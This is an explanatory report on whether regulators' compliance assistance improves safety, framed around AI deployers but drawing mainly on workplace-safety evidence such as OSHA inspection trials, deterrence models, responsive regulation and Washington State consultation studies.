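# Regulators' Compliance Assistance and Safety in AI Deployment

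## What compliance assistance is and how it could improve safety

Compliance assistance is help that a regulator provides or funds so that firms can understand and follow the rules. It ranges from a web page to a day on the factory floor with a safety engineer. Regulators offer it alongside two enforcement tools, inspections and citations. In an inspection, an official visits a firm to check compliance and can order changes or start penalty proceedings. A citation is a formal finding that a firm has broken a rule, and it often carries a fine. AI regulators, meaning any public bodies that administer rules on AI, such as the European AI Office, have begun to advise organisations too, but most of the research so far on whether advice works comes from workplace safety and environmental protection.

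American states built up many advice programmes during the 1990s, mainly for small businesses. *Competing Visions* (Rechtschaffen, 2000) lists workshops, newsletters, fact sheets, web pages, plain-English guides and technical assistance visits. The states reasoned that small firms often lack the expertise to work out which environmental rules apply to them, and that a programme for a whole industry can reach more of these firms than permits and inspections. Other regulators run help desks that answer questions by telephone or email.

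Compliance assistance involves a trade-off between reach and detail. A fact sheet costs almost nothing per reader, but its writer has never seen the reader's workshop. In an on-site consultation, which the firm usually requests, an adviser finds hazards and recommends fixes without imposing a penalty. The adviser can notice a missing guard on a particular saw but can visit only a few firms a week. In some programmes, according to Rechtschaffen, the firm must promise to correct any violations promptly in exchange for its site evaluation. In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tests a product with a regulator's supervision and advice, often with limited protection from fines.

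Nearly all compliance assistance is voluntary, so its effect depends heavily on take-up, the share of firms offered a service that use it. Managers may avoid a service if they suspect that the adviser will pass notes to an inspector. Some regulators therefore adopt a separation of roles, with rules that keep advisers and what they learn apart from inspectors and penalties.

Organisations that need advice on AI often use systems that someone else built. A hospital that buys software to flag possible tumours on scans is a deployer, because it uses an AI system in its own work. The provider is the company that developed the software and put it on the market, and it chose the training data and ran the tests. The hospital decides which scans go through the software, who looks at the results and what a radiologist should do if they disagree with them. It can cause harm even if the software is sound,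 and it may have nobody on staff who knows the rules on AI. In that respect it is more like the small firms that the American states were trying to help than like a software company.

### Why firms break rules

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, gives three types of explanation for non-compliance. People may not know or understand the rule, may be unwilling to follow it, or may be unable to. Advice and penalties affect each problem differently.

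Ignorance is the obvious case for advice. An old legal principle puts the duty to know the law on the people who must obey it. The OECD replies that this principle dates from a time when laws were far fewer and simpler, and that a state which issues many complex rules cannot assume that businesses will work them out unaided. The law professor Coglianese (2024), in *Revisiting Bowles’s Aphorism*, makes a related point: as rules accumulate, managers find it harder to know all their obligations. There is some direct evidence that knowledge matters. Winter and May (2001), in *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, tested several explanations on data about Danish farmers and found that awareness of the rules played a critical role. (A farmer who means to comply has more reason to read the rules in the first place, so part of that link may run the other way.)

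A firm can also know a rule and not notice that it is breaking it. *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct* (Scholz 1997) describes managers as busy people who deal with the most pressing problem while risks elsewhere grow, sometimes to a level that a fully informed manager would want to avoid. This happens most easily with rare and costly accidents, because the warning signs are few and hard to read. The threat of a fine may prompt such a firm to look harder, but a visiting adviser or inspector can show it where to look. Even a citation identifies the rule the firm has broken, so teaching and punishing are not entirely separate.

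A firm that knows the rule but cannot meet it may be short of skill, staff or money. Advice can supply the skill, but a firm that cannot afford a new ventilation system would also need funding, such as a grant from the regulator. A fine leaves the firm with even less money, though the threat of one may persuade the owner to hire somebody competent. An order to stop work removes the hazard whether or not the firm can afford the fix.

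The remaining firms know the rule and could meet it, but find it cheaper not to. Penalties are the natural instrument for them. Coglianese observes that regulation exists because private incentives diverge from public goals, and that a new rule does not make those incentives disappear. Advice doesn't either, though it may change the minds of some owners who have overestimated the cost of a fix or never added up what accidents cost. An owner who has calculated these costs correctly has no reason to reconsider because someone explains the rule again.

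### A simple model of compliance

These causes fit into a small model. Suppose that a firm complies if it knows the rule and if

c ≤ pF + b

where c is the cost of complying, p is the chance of a penalty, F is the size of the fine, and b is everything else the firm gains by complying, such as fewer accidents, a better reputation or the owner's satisfaction in obeying the law. Inability shows up as a very high c.

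In an invented example, a workshop's machine guard costs $2,000, the chance of a penalty is 5%, the fine is $10,000 and the other benefits of the guard are worth $1,000. The right-hand side is $500 plus $1,000, or $1,500, so the owner doesn't install the guard. Doubling the chance of a penalty raises the total to $2,000, just enough to justify installing it. An adviser who tells the owner about an adequate guard for $1,400 also makes installation worthwhile, without any change in p or F.

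In practice, owners respond to the chance of a penalty as they perceive it, and a regulator can sometimes raise that perceived chance by sending a letter. In an experiment that Short, Toffel and colleagues (2026) report in *Sending a Message*, a letter that stressed the risk of inspection improved compliance more overall than friendlier letters did.

An industry's compliance rate is the share of firms that know the rule multiplied by the share of those firms that find it worth obeying. In a hypothetical industry where 60% of firms know the rule and 70% of those find it worth obeying, 42% of all firms comply. Advice that raises knowledge to 80% would increase compliance to 56%, while tougher enforcement that raises willingness to 85% would increase it to 51%. Doing both would increase it to 68%.

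Separately, the two measures add 14 and 9 percentage points, a total of 23, but together they add 26. Out of every 100 firms, the campaign informs 20 that had not known the rule. The extra three points come from three of those 20 firms, which comply only when the regulator uses both measures. They would have ignored the leaflet under the old penalties, and would not have heard of the rule if the regulator had only raised the penalties. So on these assumptions, advice and enforcement each make the other more effective.

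The example makes two questionable assumptions. The first is that newly informed firms are as willing to comply as the rest. They may never have looked up the rule because they did not much care about it. If only 40% of them would obey it, the campaign on its own adds eight percentage points instead of 14. The second assumption is that the two measures are independent, which is false if the regulator pays for advice by cutting inspections. If knowledge rises to 80% but willingness falls from 70% to 50% as firms notice that inspectors have stopped coming, compliance ends at 40%, slightly below where it began.

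### Deterrence

Deterrence is compliance that comes from expecting to be caught and punished. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) set out the idea in the form that later economists adopted. Becker assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds the utility of using the same time and resources elsewhere. If Y is the gain from the offence, f the punishment in money terms and p the probability of conviction, the expected utility is pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), which falls when either p or f rises. The number of offences a person commits is then a function O(p, f, u), where u covers all other influences, including the income available from legal work.

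Catching offenders costs money, so Becker does not recommend preventing every offence. He looks for the probability of conviction (p) and the severity of punishment (f) that minimise society's total loss from offences, policing and punishment. If offenders cared only about the product of p and f, the cheapest policy would be a very small chance of a very large penalty. But he adds that judges or juries may be unwilling to convict when the penalty is so severe.

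Advice has a small place in this theory. Becker says that offences would fall, through u, if "education" made people more law-abiding. He seems to mean people's attitude to the law more than their knowledge of it. He also says that his approach does not assume perfect knowledge. According to Scholz, those who applied such models to companies were less careful. They assumed that companies were fully informed, that statutes defined misconduct unambiguously, that legal punishment was the main reason to comply, and that agencies detected and punished violations as well as their resources allowed. If firms are fully informed, the 60% in the example above becomes 100%, and firms would learn nothing from a leaflet.

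### Cooperative enforcement

*Going by the Book* (Bardach and Kagan, 1982) begins with the mismatch between uniform rules and varied workplaces. In its opening case, an inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, told a large aluminium company to add rear exits to the lunchrooms in a smelting plant, because a rule on public gathering places required a second way out. The lunchrooms had cinder-block walls, and their doors opened onto side corridors, away from the molten metal. Ten new exits would cost $60,000, and the company's safety director said he could use that money to reduce real risks elsewhere.

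Bardach and Kagan then imagine how an OSHA official might reply. The agency covers almost five million workplaces and cannot write a rule to suit each one. Inspectors who were free to waive rules would be open to manipulation and bribery, and where the system must err, it should err on the side of safety. Bardach and Kagan consider both positions sound, but they draw on interviews with officials and businesses to argue that the most successful regulation comes from applying rules flexibly.

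Scholz describes a bargain, made possible by flexibility, in which the inspector overlooks minor violations and the firm in return takes some step that reduces a greater harm at lower cost. Both sides gain, but each is tempted to cheat. The firm can exaggerate what it has done, and the inspector can accept the voluntary improvement and then insist on correcting every minor violation anyway. The bargain can hold if the two expect to meet again and the gains from later meetings outweigh the immediate gain from cheating.

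Cooperative enforcement overlaps with compliance assistance but is not the same. In cooperative enforcement, an inspector who could issue a citation chooses to give advice instead. In compliance assistance such as an on-site consultation, the adviser may have no power to punish, and the agency that funds the adviser may be fining other firms heavily at the same time.

### Responsive regulation

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) examine when a regulator should persuade and when it should punish. They recommend a strategy that game theorists call tit-for-tat, in which the regulator cooperates first, punishes the firm if it cheats, and cooperates again once the firm reforms. They arrange the possible responses in an "enforcement pyramid". Most activity takes place at the base, where officials try persuasion, and compliance assistance belongs there too. If a firm does not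 respond, the regulator escalates to a warning letter, then a civil fine, criminal prosecution, temporary suspension of the firm's licence, and finally permanent revocation.

They give several reasons for starting at the base. Persuasion is inexpensive, whereas a mining inspectorate that prefers to prosecute will spend more time in court than in mines. Firms that face punishment from the outset look for loopholes, and the state responds with ever more specific rules to close them. Managers who think of themselves as responsible resent officials who assume the worst, and become less cooperative. Friendly inspectors also learn more. Braithwaite watched many encounters in which a mine's safety director or a nursing home's head nurse took the inspector aside and pointed out a problem that head office had refused to pay to fix. And where technology changes quickly, detailed rules cannot keep up,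 so officials have to rely more on persuasion.

Compliance assistance works only if the regulator can also impose penalties of increasing severity. A regulator that can only shut a firm down will rarely dare to do so, and the firm knows this, so it has little reason to heed polite requests. Intermediate penalties make the threat believable. They also discourage firms from stalling in the hope of a cheaper settlement, because delay brings a heavier penalty.

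Ayres and Braithwaite concede that persuasion fails with a purely profit-seeking firm that the regulator will meet only once. Their evidence is mostly qualitative and comes from Braithwaite's interviews with executives and his observation of inspections, in industries including coal mining, pharmaceuticals and nursing homes. It is good evidence that managers act from mixed motives, some of which work against the firm's interests. They acknowledge that it does not show how common each mix of motives is. It also does not measure how much safer a persuasive regulator makes the firms it oversees.

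### What unpunished violations do to firms that comply

A regulator that starts with persuasion leaves some violations unpunished, and firms that have paid to comply may notice. A competitor that skips the ventilation system can undercut them on price. In the model, b falls for the honest firm because part of the satisfaction of obeying a rule comes from knowing that others obey it too.

Ayres and Braithwaite want tough action against cheats, partly to protect the sense of fairness of firms that comply. They cite Chester Bowles, who ran price controls in the United States during the Second World War. By their account, he concluded that 20% of firms would comply with any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would probably comply as long as the 5% faced a credible threat. Officials and scholars have repeated those figures in many countries. But Coglianese went back to Bowles's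 memoir and found that he put the dishonest share at 2 or 3%. Bowles thought the 75% wanted to be honest and were determined not to be suckers. He was writing about individual motorists under a wartime ban on driving for pleasure, and he had no systematic research behind his numbers.

Resentment at following rules that others break is still a believable motive for a business owner. But Coglianese cites an estimate by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that perhaps as many as 75% of major polluters violate their requirements every year. If violations are that common, a regulator cannot assume that most businesses comply willingly and only a few cheat. The right mix of advice and penalties depends on how many of those polluters were cheating and how many were confused, which the estimate does not show.

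Rechtschaffen (1998), in *Deterrence vs. Cooperation and the Evolving Theory of Environmental Enforcement*, argues that many American businesses regard a substantial part of environmental law as illegitimate, and that it is naive to abandon deterrence in the belief that they will comply as law-abiding citizens. He would keep deterrence as the foundation and build more advice into it. He also points out that agencies rarely practise pure deterrence. Most violations bring no sanction or only a minor, informal one, so in practice the argument is about how much to rely on deterrence and how much on advice.

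### How to tell whether advice works

Comparing firms that took advice with firms that did not will not settle whether advice improves safety, because firms that ask for help differ from those that do not (a selection effect). An owner who invites a safety adviser probably cares about safety already and might have had fewer injuries anyway. If firms call for help only when they are in trouble, the comparison could instead make advice look less effective than it is.

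Compliance assistance can also look more effective than it is when firms seek it after an unusually bad year. A better year tends to follow even without any intervention, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Suppose a plant averages 10 injuries a year, has 16 in one year through bad luck, and calls in a consultant. A return to 10 the next year looks like a 38% improvement, but the consultant may have contributed nothing. Inspections can look more effective than they are for the same reason if the regulator sends inspectors to the firms with the worst recent records.

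A randomised trial deals with both problems. Researchers assign firms at random to a treatment or comparison group, so the groups start out alike on average and they can attribute a later difference to the treatment. Such trials have been scarce. Short and colleagues cite a 2018 review that found no experimental treatments in the empirical scholarship on environmental law. When the treatment is voluntary advice, firms still choose whether to accept it, so researchers have to compare all the firms offered it with all those that were not. Low take-up then dilutes the result. If 30% of firms accept a visit and the visit cuts their injuries by 20%, injuries across the whole group fall by only about 6%.

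It also matters whether researchers count outputs, compliance or outcomes. Outputs are what a regulator does, such as visits and fines. Compliance is measured by how many violations remain. Outcomes are the injuries or emissions that the rules exist to reduce. A common measure of injuries is the claims rate, the number of workers' compensation claims per unit of work. Outputs are the easiest to collect, and Rechtschaffen reports that the EPA traditionally judged its enforcement by counting inspections, enforcement actions and penalties. Better measures need planning, but according to the OECD's *Regulating for Effectiveness*, fewer than half of OECD member countries build benchmarks and performance indicators into rules when they design them. Violations are easier to count than injuries, but the count can be misleading. Ten new exits would have brought the smelter's lunchrooms into compliance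 but, if the safety director was right, would have prevented no injuries.

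## What inspections and penalties achieve

A regulator that pays for an adviser could have paid for an inspector instead, so the value of advice depends partly on what an inspector would have achieved. Researchers have measured the effect of inspections most carefully in American workplaces, where safety agencies chose some sites at random. In the largest of these studies, an inspection reduced serious injuries at the site by somewhere between 4% and 9% over the next few years.

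### How an inspection changes a workplace

OSHA and the state agencies that work with it oversee about 8 million workplaces and can visit fewer than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). Many visits follow an accident or a complaint. Li and Singleton's *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (2017) reports 19,293 of these reactive federal inspections in fiscal year 2015, and 16,527 that OSHA had planned in advance.

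From 1999 to 2014, OSHA's largest scheme for planned inspections was Site-Specific Targeting. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) reports that OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces a year in hazardous industries and put the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a primary list and about 7,000 more on a secondary list. If an area office could not inspect every site on its list, it entered the number it could manage into OSHA's software, which selected that many at random.

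The inspector arrived unannounced, explained that the site had a relatively high injury rate, and walked through it looking for hazards. At a closing meeting, the inspector went over any violations with managers and sometimes employees. A few weeks later, OSHA issued a citation for the violations, typically with a fine. The firm could appeal, and OSHA often reduced the fine if the firm had fixed the problem immediately.

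At the same meeting, the inspector usually discussed the strengths and weaknesses of the firm's safety programme and explained what a good programme contains. An ordinary inspection therefore includes some free advice, and studies of inspections measure the combined effect of the advice and the threat of penalties.

An inspection could reduce injuries because the firm fixes the cited hazard or learns from the inspector, or because its managers now think another visit is more likely. Mendeloff and Gray (2005) discuss another explanation, that an inspection makes managers pay more attention to safety. If so, it could also prevent injuries unrelated to the cited violation.

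### The California study

Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency, randomly selected workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection from 1996 to 2006. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of the inspected firms with 409 that had not been inspected, all with a single site and at least ten employees. They matched each inspected firm with an uninspected one in the same industry and region, choosing the closest in number of employees when several qualified.

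They counted workers' compensation claims because employers' own injury logs can mislead. Inspectors often find incomplete logs and order firms to keep fuller ones, which makes injuries appear to rise. Levine (2012) told a congressional subcommittee, for example, that after OSHA fined a handful of big factories millions of dollars each for keeping bad records in the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by the largest manufacturers more than doubled.

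On average, inspections reduced annual injuries by 9.4% and workers' compensation costs by 26%. Some evidence indicated that the effect on injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period studied. The larger fall in costs suggests that inspections prevented severe injuries in particular, although a few very expensive claims can strongly affect a cost estimate.

The researchers also tested whether inspections drove firms out of business or reduced employment. Of the inspected firms, 4.4% did not survive until 2006, compared with 5.6% of the comparison firms, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Employment, payroll and sales showed no significant change either. The 95% confidence interval for employment runs from a fall of 0.5% to a rise of 5.8%, which makes a substantial average loss of jobs unlikely. The interval for sales is wider, from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%,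 so the study could have missed a substantial drop in sales.

Levine described the study as a randomised controlled trial, but the US Department of Labor classed it as nonexperimental and rated its causal evidence "moderate". The researchers did not have the list of firms from which Cal/OSHA had drawn its sample, so they could not compare the firms it drew with those it passed over. Instead, they matched inspected firms with uninspected firms in general. Some of these uninspected firms may have been selected but never visited, since inspectors had some discretion. The two groups did have similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes it more likely that the inspections caused the later difference.

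### The federal trial

Site-Specific Targeting allowed a cleaner test because the researchers had OSHA's target lists for 2001 to 2010 and could compare the listed sites that the software drew with those it did not. They also published their analysis plan in advance.

*A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, from Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy that supported the work, reports the main result of that plan. Among 13,251 workplaces, selection for inspection led to a 3% drop over four years in injuries that kept someone off work. Inspectors reached only about 80% of the selected sites, so an actual visit reduced these injuries by an estimated 4%, or 0.8 injuries. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

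In the published paper, Johnson and colleagues report a larger effect, with each inspection leading to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. The two estimates differ mostly in how they treat sites that the software did not draw at first, many of which OSHA later inspected. According to the paper's appendix, inspectors had visited 78% of the selected sites by the fourth year after the draw, but also 28% of the others, so selection raised the chance of a visit by only 50 percentage points. In this version of the analysis, selection reduced serious injuries by 3.5%. Dividing that by 0.5 gives a rough effect of 7% per visit, compared with 9% from the researchers' own correction.

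Arnold Ventures calls its 4% estimate conservative because the estimate ignores later inspections in the comparison group. It adds that correcting for those inspections is difficult because their effects would follow a different pattern over time. The true effect may lie between the two figures. At the higher figure, an inspection is worth about $125,000 to society, roughly 35 times what it costs OSHA, although that ratio leaves out what employers spend on fixing hazards.

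Li and Singleton studied the same programme by comparing sites just above the injury-rate cutoff for the primary list with sites just below it. They found that inspections reduced the rate of injuries leading to time off, restricted work or a job transfer by 20% in the first calendar year after the inspection cycle, but had no effect in later years. This is hard to reconcile with the lasting benefit in California. Their estimate applies only to sites near the cutoff, and when they used the 2007 data alone, the effect was small and statistically insignificant.

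OSHA could also have prevented more injuries with the same number of visits. It chose sites by their injury rates in a single year, two years earlier, and a single year's rate depends a lot on chance. Johnson and colleagues estimate that targeting the sites with the worst injury records over several years would have averted 1.9 times as many injuries. Choosing sites with a machine-learning model that predicted injuries would have raised this to 2.1 times, and using one that predicted which sites would improve most after a visit would have raised it to 2.2 times. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), an article by the researchers for The Regulatory Review, puts the potential gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over a decade.

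Conversable Economist observes that the simple rule captures most of the benefit, and a regulator can explain it to employers more easily than a machine-learning model. A consultation service that waits for firms to call has much less control over which firms it visits.

### Firms that inspectors do not visit

Inspectors reach so few sites that their direct effect on the total number of injuries is small. If they visited 1% of workplaces, chose ones with five times the average number of injuries, and reduced injuries there by 9%, injuries across all workplaces would fall by only 0.45%. To achieve much more, inspections have to influence firms that inspectors never visit.

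There is good evidence that inspecting one site affects the same company's other sites. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2017) used OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting lottery to measure this effect. One inspection reduced the serious-injury rate by 2.2% at the company's other sites across the country, and by 7.7% at those in the same region. The study detected no effect on other companies, even in the same industry and zip code. A head office may respond to a citation at one plant by changing procedures at all of them. It also has a legal reason to do so, because OSHA can treat the same violation at another site as a repeat offence.

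A higher risk of inspection did not improve safety by itself either. OSHA was about 30 percentage points more likely to inspect sites just above its injury-rate cutoffs than sites just below them. But among sites that OSHA did not select, Johnson and colleagues found no difference in later injuries between the two sides of the cutoff.

This is weaker evidence against deterrence than it seems, because these firms' managers probably did not know that their chance of a penalty had risen. OSHA did not tell firms they were on the list until an inspector arrived, and the cutoffs usually changed from year to year.

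Publicity may explain why some penalties do affect other firms. Johnson and colleagues cite earlier work by Johnson finding that OSHA press releases about penalties improved compliance at nearby workplaces in the same industry.

Fines for water pollution seem to have a particularly large effect on plants that were not fined. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, estimate that one additional fine reduces the violation rate across a whole state by about two-thirds in the following year. Most of the reduction comes from these other plants, as the regulator gains a reputation for being willing to punish.

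Comparing this result directly with the OSHA studies is risky because those studies count injuries and estimate the effect of a visit, whether or not it led to a fine. Regulators also do not impose fines at random, and a state that starts fining polluters may also be getting stricter in other ways. Still, if the estimate is roughly right, a regulator that replaced fines with confidential advice would lose most of the fines' benefit, because other plants would have nothing to react to.

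### What the reviews conclude

*A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety* (Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues, 2016) covers 43 studies, selected from 11,947 citations in 13 databases. It found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, and weaker evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect. The review also found awareness campaigns effective, according to *Inspections with penalties help reduce workplace injuries* (Cottrill, 2016).

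Inspectors issue penalties where they find violations, so a site that escapes a penalty may have had little to correct. In that case, no visitor could have reduced its injuries by much. If injuries fall little at such sites, that doesn't show that visits without fines are useless, or that visits from advisers are, because firms that ask for a consultation may have plenty to correct. To isolate the effect of the penalty, researchers would need to compare fined and unfined sites with similar hazards.

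The size of the penalty also seems to matter. Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health*, cite studies in which high penalties made enforcement more effective and low ones did not. They also cite studies in which inspections worked better when they ended with an order to make changes. They warn against generalising from these results, since an inspectorate may need orders and fines only for the firms that ignore its first letter.

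A review for Cochrane, a network best known for reviewing medical treatments, was much more cautious. In *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, Mischke, Verbeek and colleagues (2013) were uncertain about the size of the effect of inspections and about the effect of fines. They thought inspections focused on a specific hazard might work better than general ones. They rated the evidence as low to very low quality and called for better-designed evaluations, such as randomised trials under realistic conditions.

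The two reviews disagree partly because they grade evidence differently. Cochrane reviews normally rate observational studies low to begin with and lower the rating further for problems such as inconsistent results. Tompa and colleagues used best-evidence synthesis, in which several sound observational studies that agree can count as strong evidence. Neither review had the published results of the federal trial.

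Schubert and colleagues pooled 12 studies and found a 25% lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces, with a confidence interval from 3% to 43%. The studies ranged from coal mine inspections to safety reviews of truck companies, and their results differed far more than chance would explain. When they pooled only the two newest studies, one of which was the federal trial, the reduction was 11%. They also cite a 2022 review by Dyreborg and colleagues, which found good evidence for a small effect, with the odds of an accident about 5% lower after three years or more.

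Most of the studies behind the 25% figure are observational, so regression to the mean may have inflated it. A reduction of 5% to 10% is therefore a fairer standard for judging advice.

Evidence on inspections that follow complaints is weaker, because the lotteries did not cover them. *Building Safer Sites* (2025), which introduces a large dataset on construction safety, reports that incidents were 17.3% less likely after inspections prompted by complaints than after other inspections, among firms matched on size, industry, region and past violations. But a site where workers are willing to complain may be safer in ways that those records do not capture. The study also compares the two kinds of inspection only with each other, so it cannot show how much either achieves compared with no inspection.

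### Differences between injuries, firms and records

Inspections prevent some injuries better than others. Li and Singleton found the clearest effects in manufacturing and weaker ones in health services. A missing machine guard is easy to see and quick to fix, but a nurse's back problem may develop over years of lifting patients. Schubert and colleagues similarly argue that muscle and joint disorders often take so long to appear that an inspection is unlikely to reduce claims for them within a year or two. This may be one reason studies of compensation claims give mixed results. In the studies Schubert and colleagues describe, claims fell at transport companies in the second year after repeated inspections, rose at construction companies in the first year, and did not change in manufacturing.

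The evidence on firm size is also inconsistent. In earlier work on manufacturing, Mendeloff and Gray found that inspections with penalties prevented injuries at smaller workplaces, especially non-union ones with fewer than 100 workers, but not at those with more than 250. But Schubert and colleagues cite a study in which repeat violations became more common after inspections at companies with up to 20 employees, and less common at companies with 250 or more. These results may be compatible, since a firm with 80 workers is very different from one with eight, and one result concerns injuries while the other concerns violations.

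Neither lottery study can settle what happens at the smallest firms, which are the ones many advice programmes serve. The California study left out firms with fewer than ten employees, and for most of its existence the survey behind the federal programme covered only workplaces with at least 40 employees.

Reported injuries may also fall after an inspection because managers who want to avoid another one leave injuries out of the log. This is a particular concern for the federal trial, which relied on figures that employers sent to OSHA.

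Johnson and colleagues counted only injuries that led to days away from work, which are harder to hide than minor ones. They found no sign that a suspicious number of sites reported injury rates just below the cutoffs. When they left out every site that OSHA had ever cited for poor record-keeping, the effect of selection grew slightly, from 3.5% to 4%. Li and Singleton found that, among sites OSHA inspected again within a year, record-keeping citations were very rare on both sides of the cutoff, at 0.32% above it and 0.35% below.

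These checks make it unlikely that the whole effect came from employers hiding injuries. They are less useful for injuries that workers never mention to their employer, which tend to be less serious.

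## On-site consultation and workplace injuries

OSHA has funded free safety visits to small and medium-sized firms since 1975. Injury claims often fall after these consultations, and at fixed workplaces in Washington State they have recently fallen by about as much as after inspections. But none of the main American studies assigned consultations at random. A firm that has just had several accidents has more reason than usual to request a consultation, so much of the fall in claims might have happened without the visit.

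### How a consultation works

State agencies and universities run OSHA's On-Site Consultation Program, mostly with federal money. According to OSHA's *On-Site Consultation Program*, they make about 20,000 visits a year. OSHA's (2023) working paper on the programme's benefits reports an average of 22,970 workplaces visited a year between 2012 and 2022, excluding three disrupted years. More than half had 25 or fewer employees, so the programme reaches many of the small firms that the inspection studies left out. But each year it visits about one in 350 of the workplaces that OSHA and its state partners oversee.

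A consultation begins when an employer contacts the state's programme and agrees on the scope of the visit. OSHA recommends a review of the whole workplace, but the employer can limit the visit to a single process or problem. Gray and Mendeloff (2026) report in *Do Variations in State Consultation Programs Affect Construction Fatality Rates?* that about half do so. On construction sites, consultants found an average of 3.3 serious hazards on full visits and 2.2 on limited visits.

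The employer then waits for an appointment. For construction firms in 2019, the typical state took 26 days to send someone, but ten states averaged more than 100 days, and Idaho averaged 238. By then, a building site may have moved to a different phase of work with different hazards.

Under OSHA's *Consultation Policies and Procedures Manual* (2023), the consultant reads the site's inspection history and three years of its injury records before the visit. At an opening meeting, the consultant confirms the scope and explains the employer's obligations. The visit cannot go ahead unless the employer agrees to let the consultant talk to workers.

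The consultant then walks through the workplace with the employer and any employee representative, and interviews randomly chosen employees, partly to compare written procedures with what people do. Even if the visit has a limited scope, the consultant must record any hazard in plain sight. According to OSHA's *What Happens During an On-Site Consultation Visit?*, consultants also point out risks that no OSHA standard covers. They may score the firm's safety management on a 58-item worksheet, which covers topics from training to the commitment of senior managers.

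At a closing meeting, the consultant reviews the hazards and possible fixes with the employer, and they agree on a deadline for correcting each serious hazard. Under the manual, the deadline should be the shortest reasonable period, given the danger and the employer's means. Until then, the employer must protect workers in some other way. If a fix could take more than 90 days, as a new ventilation system might, the employer must submit a plan and report on progress at least every three months.

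After the visit, the consultant sends the employer a written report that lists the hazards and the deadlines for correcting them. According to OSHA, the employer must post this list where workers can see it for at least three days or until the hazards are corrected, whichever is longer. There is no fine, and the consultant shares the findings with inspectors only if the employer fails to correct a serious hazard, which rarely happens.

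Consultation is voluntary, but an employer who accepts it must fix any serious hazards the consultant finds. Workers also know what those hazards are and the deadline for fixing them. If consultations reduce injuries, these commitments may be part of the reason, so a help desk or a leaflet might not work as well.

### The Washington State studies

Washington State runs its own workplace safety enforcement and consultations, and its Department of Labor and Industries employs the inspectors and consultants. Since 2002, researchers at the same department have compared claims rates at firms that had an inspection, a consultation or neither. They count only "compensable" claims, most of which involve at least four days of lost work.

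Each annual study compares a firm's claims rate in the year of the visit with its rate in the following year. The researchers include only firms with a single location, at least the equivalent of five full-time workers, and no visit in the previous two years. They adjust for the firm's size and its claims in those two years.

In 2012 Foley and colleagues pooled the first ten studies, covering visits from 1999 to 2008. They separated fixed-site industries, such as factories, schools and farms, from non-fixed-site industries, such as construction and trucking, where the place of work keeps changing. After consultations, claims rates fell by an average of 4.9% at fixed-site firms and 5.2% at non-fixed-site firms. After inspections, they fell by 11.2% and 7.2% respectively. According to an early report of the findings, Safety+Health's *Inspections may help safety and the bottom line*, the effect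 was largest at firms that received a citation, where claims fell by up to 20% more than at uninspected workplaces.

Foley (2025), in *DOSH Compliance Effectiveness in Washington State, 2022-2023*, describes the pooled results as strong evidence that both kinds of visit reduce claims. However, the falls for consultations were modest compared with the general trend. Across all the annual studies up to 2022, claims at firms without a visit fell by about 3% a year.

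Consultations at fixed-site firms have looked much better since then. The table shows Foley's five-year averages for visits in fiscal years 2018 to 2022. The two right-hand columns exclude musculoskeletal disorders, such as back strain from lifting.

| Change in claims rate | Fixed-site, all claims | Non-fixed-site, all claims | Fixed-site, excluding musculoskeletal | Non-fixed-site, excluding musculoskeletal |
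|---|---|---|---|---|
| No visit | −1.2% | −3.1% | +1.0% | −0.1% |
| Consultation | −21.3% | +13.8% | −10.7% | +7.8% |
| Inspection | −21.8% | −6.8% | −20.8% | −15.8% |
| Inspection with citation | −24.7% | −8.3% | −26.5% | −18.0% |
| Inspection without citation | −15.5% | −4.6% | −10.4% | −12.8% |

At fixed-site firms, claims fell by about 20 percentage points more after a consultation than at firms with no visit. The difference was almost exactly the same for inspected firms. Claims also fell further after consultations than after inspections that ended without a citation, though some of the uncited firms probably had little to correct.

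Consultations do less well when musculoskeletal disorders are excluded. The decline after consultations at fixed-site firms halves, to 10.7%, while the decline after inspections hardly changes. Washington has no specific rule on the hazards that cause these disorders, so inspectors may pay them less attention. A consultant can suggest a hoist or a better way to lift whether or not there is a rule. If the difference is real, advice is most useful for hazards that no specific rule covers.

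The 13.8% rise after consultations at non-fixed-site firms is the most troubling figure in the table, but it comes from very few firms. Of the 17,999 firms in the 2025 study, only 101 had a consultation, 42 of them in non-fixed-site industries. If those 42 firms had 20 workers each and two claims per 100 workers a year, they would expect about 17 claims a year in total, and chance alone could easily change that total by five or six, or about a third, from one year to the next. Even averages over five such years would typically change by around 15% by chance.

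The results vary widely from year to year. Non-fixed-site claims fell by 15.8% after consultations in fiscal year 2019, rose by 20.7% after those in 2020, and fell by 3.0% after those in 2022. *DOSH Compliance Effectiveness in Washington State, 2020-2021* (Foley, 2023) describes the 2020 results for these industries as far outside the normal range and suggests that the pandemic may have affected them.

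*DOSH Compliance Effectiveness in Washington State, 2019-2020* (Foley, 2022) shows how little a single year of data can establish. Claims fell by 12.5% at 138 fixed-site firms after a consultation and rose by 9.3% at those with no visit. Even this large gap narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.074). The result for inspections, which covered twice as many firms, met it (p = 0.043). At 61 non-fixed-site firms, the change after consultations did not differ significantly from the change at firms with no visit (p = 0.93). Claims fell further after inspections with citations than after those without, but that difference was not significant either.

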